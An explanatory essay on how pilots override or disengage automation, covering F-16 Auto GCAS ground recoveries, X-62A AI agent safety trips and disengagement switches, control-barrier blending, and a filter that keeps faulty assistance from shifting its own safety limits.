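FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces a set of open-source versions of the system, explains that its purpose comes last because pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, and then it protects nobody. As an example of the first rule, the project says that the system switches itself off if it cannot confirm which way up the aeroplane is, because pulling up while upside down would fly the aeroplane into the ground.

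To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The *nuisance budget* was the developers' term for the time between the point when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point when it can still clear the ground. In the 30-degree dive, the aeroplane loses 100 metres of height each second. With a budget of one second, chosen for illustration, the recovery would have to start between about 330 and 230 metres.

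Waiting also makes each intervention more likely to be needed. Aviation Today (2018) explains that a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have reacted. Suppose pilots dive towards the ground 1,000 times and fail to notice the danger in 10 of those dives. A system that acts before pilots normally pull up would intervene 1,000 times, and only 1 per cent of its recoveries would be necessary. If it waited until all but five of the attentive pilots had pulled up, it would intervene 15 times, and two-thirds of its recoveries would be necessary.

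Acting late leaves little room for an error in the map or the aeroplane's position, so the designers included height buffers. Edwards Air Force Base, home of the Air Force's test centre, reports that engineers have adjusted the buffers and the path predictions since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance recoveries.

### The stick and the paddle switch

An airliner's autopilot should give way when a pilot pushes hard against it. The same rule would be dangerous during an automatic ground recovery, because a disoriented pilot may be pushing towards the ground. Griffin and colleagues write that the recovery function must sometimes be able to cancel the pilot's inputs.

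Their design for older F-16s, which have analogue flight control computers, adds the recovery command to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals. If the recovery requires a command R while the pilot commands H, the recovery function can send A = R − H, so the total is still R. The steering motor in the racing system described earlier cancels the driver's torque in the same way. Moving the stick may therefore not be enough to stop a recovery, and it is unclear how far a pilot can modify one by pulling or pushing.

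The clearer override is the paddle switch, a small lever on the front of the F-16's stick. Holding it interrupts both the autopilot and an automatic recovery. On F-16s with digital flight control computers, the recovery function is part of the autopilot software, so it makes sense for one switch to stop both. In the switch model, holding the paddle sets a to 0 and leaves e and h at 1. The pilot keeps the normal stick and the computers that stabilise the aeroplane, and loses only the automatic recovery.

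A switch that the pilot has to hold suits a function that is usually right. A disoriented pilot is unlikely to operate the switch by pushing the stick the wrong way, and a pilot who loses consciousness will probably let go. Lyons and colleagues note that pilots can also turn the whole system off. This disengagement carries the usual risk that the pilot will forget to turn the system back on.

Auto GCAS cannot rely on an authority limit like that of the redesigned MCAS, because a recovery near the ground needs a hard roll and a hard pull. Its designers instead limited when it may act and how long it keeps control.

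### Saves, false recoveries and trust

The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (Kamlet, 2018) reports that by July 2018 more than five F-16 pilots had credited it with saving their lives. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and that it reached the F-35 in 2019.

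The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 has had no controlled flight into terrain in the more than eight years since installation. If the fleet had previously lost an average of one aeroplane a year this way, the chance of eight years without a loss at that rate would be about 1 in 3,000. That would be strong evidence of an improvement, although the Air Force may also have changed how much its F-16s fly and how many have the system.

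Nobody seems to have published how often the system starts an unnecessary recovery or fails to start a necessary one. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents, but Lyons and colleagues describe this as a design figure based on past accidents. The figure does not measure how often the system switches itself off in service because of doubtful data. A count of saves also leaves out any crashes that pilots avoided by overriding bad recoveries.

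Evidence on trust comes mainly from interviews that Lyons and colleagues held with 15 test pilots. The pilots cared most about false alarms. They trusted the system because they had seen it work, because its wings-level pull-up matched their training, and because two arrow-shaped marks on the display in front of them move together as a recovery approaches. These reasons are plausible, but test pilots had more chance than most to see the system demonstrated, so the interviews cannot show whether pilots in ordinary squadrons trust it or leave it switched on.

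Too much trust would also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expect the system to save them, and might even use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go. The tests that set the nuisance budget were based on the assumption that pilots would fly as they had before.

### How an agent's commands reach the X-62A's controls

The X-62A began as a flying simulator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* explains that its computers could make it handle like a different aeroplane for a pilot using a second control stick. The Air Force renamed it in 2021 during an upgrade that prepared it for autonomous flight.

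The two cockpits separate the experiment from the normal controls. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001) describes the customer sitting in front and the pilot in command sitting behind, with all the primary controls. The experimental computers connect to the F-16's flight control computer through automatic monitors and a pilot disengagement function. Calspan, which developed the simulation system, says the system runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it.

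A Lockheed Martin module called the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS) connects new software to the aeroplane. In flights that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the software commanded a roll rate and a *load factor*, which is how hard the aeroplane pulls, in g. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate. Lower-level computers then worked out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. A machine-learning agent's commands probably take a similar route.

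This arrangement allows a selective cutout, because disconnecting the experimental computers removes the agent's commands but leaves the safety pilot with the F-16's own controls, computers and actuators. Engineers can therefore test software they have not proved safe. In 2001 they could change a program in less than an hour, because the aeroplane could fly without the experimental computers.

### Automatic and manual disengagement

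The monitors check more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aeroplane approaches a limit, a *safety trip* disengages the experimental system, stabilises the aeroplane and gives control to the safety pilot. Thurling and Landers give −2.44 to +6.8 g as an example of a permitted range. The present limits may differ, although The Air Current reports that the 2022 upgrade left the core trip system unchanged.

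The trips monitor the aeroplane's condition, so they work even if nobody foresaw the agent's fault. But an agent can make a bad decision without exceeding any limit, for instance by turning towards an aircraft that the monitors don't track. The safety pilot has to catch such errors.

Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots can disengage the agent independently with a switch. After an automatic disengagement, the pilot takes over an aeroplane that the system has already begun to stabilise. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that at first "things still look like they're going bad", so the pilot almost has to take a breath before reacting. After a manual disengagement, the pilot has the normal controls but may take over in a steep bank close to another aircraft.

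An unnecessary trip does little harm, so engineers can set the limits well inside what the aeroplane can withstand. Auto GCAS, however, has to wait until almost the last moment, because an unnecessary recovery takes control from a pilot who was flying properly.

### The flights so far

Agents first flew the aeroplane in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to AFRL. I-Connect007's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA* reports 21 test flights in less than a year, which probably include those 12. In that time the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software and staged the first dogfight between an agent and a human pilot, in September 2023. The safety pilots did not have to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many automatic trips occurred.

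The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin has since tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, with test pilots aboard who could disengage it. In April 2026, an AI agent used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) both report 27 intercepts in eight flights. The main advance was the use of live sensor data, since earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated inputs.

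Neither account gives the number of attempts, safety trips or pilot disengagements. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded without help, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A separate test that month tried out rules to keep an agent within limits set by its operators. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes these rules but gives no results.

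DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that an agent was flying another aeroplane, an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

### Blending the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre

A safety trip ends the experiment, which is a nuisance when the purpose is to fly close to a limit. Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. It uses a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive while the aeroplane can still return to safety and zero at the boundary. The software mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary:

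command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how suddenly the backup takes over. If β is 0.5, the backup's weight is less than 1 per cent when h is 10, 37 per cent when h is 2 and 100 per cent when h is 0.

In these tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, load factor and position over five flights and 14 test points. In one test, the aeroplane stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot kept pushing towards both. The pilot always kept some control, because λ never reached 1.

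The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, partly because the software used a simplified model of the aeroplane. The aeroplane also bobbed gently near the height limits as authority passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Engineers could reduce the bobbing by making the backup take over more strongly, but the pilot would then have less control near those limits.

The blending works well if the software accounts for every danger. This version did not track other aircraft, so it would resist a pilot who needed to cross a boundary to avoid one. The system therefore needs a control that turns it off completely. One test ended when the pilot took over and disengaged the system.

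### When unsafe assistance shifts its own limits

Such limits can fail if the computer calculates them from a value that the automation is already changing. Suppose a monitor lets a pilot's workload rise no more than 2 units above its present level. A faulty function raises the workload from 10 to 12, and the monitor recalculates the ceiling as 14. After five such steps the workload is 20, although no step exceeded the limit.

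Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, found a weakness in their earlier filter, which keeps the pilot's workload within a changing range. They measure workload as y² + (dy/dt)², where y is the pilot's control command, so both large and rapid commands count. When they simulated assistance that steadily worsened, the permitted range shifted with it and the filter let the bad commands through.

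The original MCAS had a simpler form of the same weakness, because each nose-down command started from the stabiliser's current position. The Auto GCAS prediction also changes with the aeroplane's path, but the computer compares it with a fixed map of the ground.

Uzun and Yildiz address this by running a second model in which the pilot flies without assistance. The computer calculates the permitted workload from this model, so a fault in the assistance cannot change it. A further limit keeps the real aeroplane close to the modelled one. At each moment, the filter chooses the assistance closest to the automatic function's request that still satisfies all the limits. Zero assistance always satisfies them, so the filter can always withdraw the automation and leave the pilot in control.

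The method was tested only in simulation, on a simplified model of an F-16 following a changing pitch angle, with a formula representing the pilot. The table compares the method's tracking error with that of the simulated pilot alone.

| Assistance | Error without the filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 30% lower | 13% lower |
| Drifting | 14% higher | 1% higher |
| Frozen | 8% higher | About the same |
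| Reversed | 62% higher | 11% higher |
| Amplified 35 times | 77% higher | 13% lower |

The filter removed most of the harm, but also more than half the benefit of working assistance. Uzun and Yildiz accept some of this loss because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.

The method also assumes that the computer can identify what the pilot is trying to follow. That is reasonable for a set pitch angle but not for a dogfight, where the pilot's goal changes from moment to moment. A gust could also make the filter withdraw good assistance, because it would move the real aeroplane away from the modelled one even if the assistance were working perfectly. Flight tests with human pilots would have to show whether this happens.

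### Stopping a brief recovery and stopping a continuous agent

How an off control should work depends partly on whether the pilot or the automation is more likely to be wrong when the pilot uses it. During a ground recovery, it is usually the pilot, who has already missed the point where an alert pilot would have pulled up. The override should therefore require a deliberate action and last only as long as the pilot holds it. An experimental agent is less proven than the pilot, so one quick action should disconnect it completely and keep it disconnected until someone re-engages it.

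| | Auto GCAS recovery | X-62A agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time in control | Seconds | Long stretches of a test flight |
| Manual control | Held paddle switch | Disengagement switch |
| What the pilot keeps | The normal stick | The F-16's own controls |
| Cost of stopping it wrongly | Possibly the aeroplane and crew | Usually a test run |
| Who notices a fault | A pilot busy with other tasks | Automatic monitors and a watching safety pilot |

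The last row matters most if agents move into ordinary service. An Auto GCAS pilot is already flying before the recovery and gets back an aeroplane that is level or climbing. A person supervising a continuous agent may have done little for several minutes and must first notice that something is wrong. The X-62A's safety pilots are test pilots whose job is to watch for this, but Lockheed Martin presents the agents as a way to free pilots to concentrate on tactical information. Pilots doing that would have the same switch as a safety pilot but would probably use it later, so a fleet aeroplane would depend more on automatic trips.
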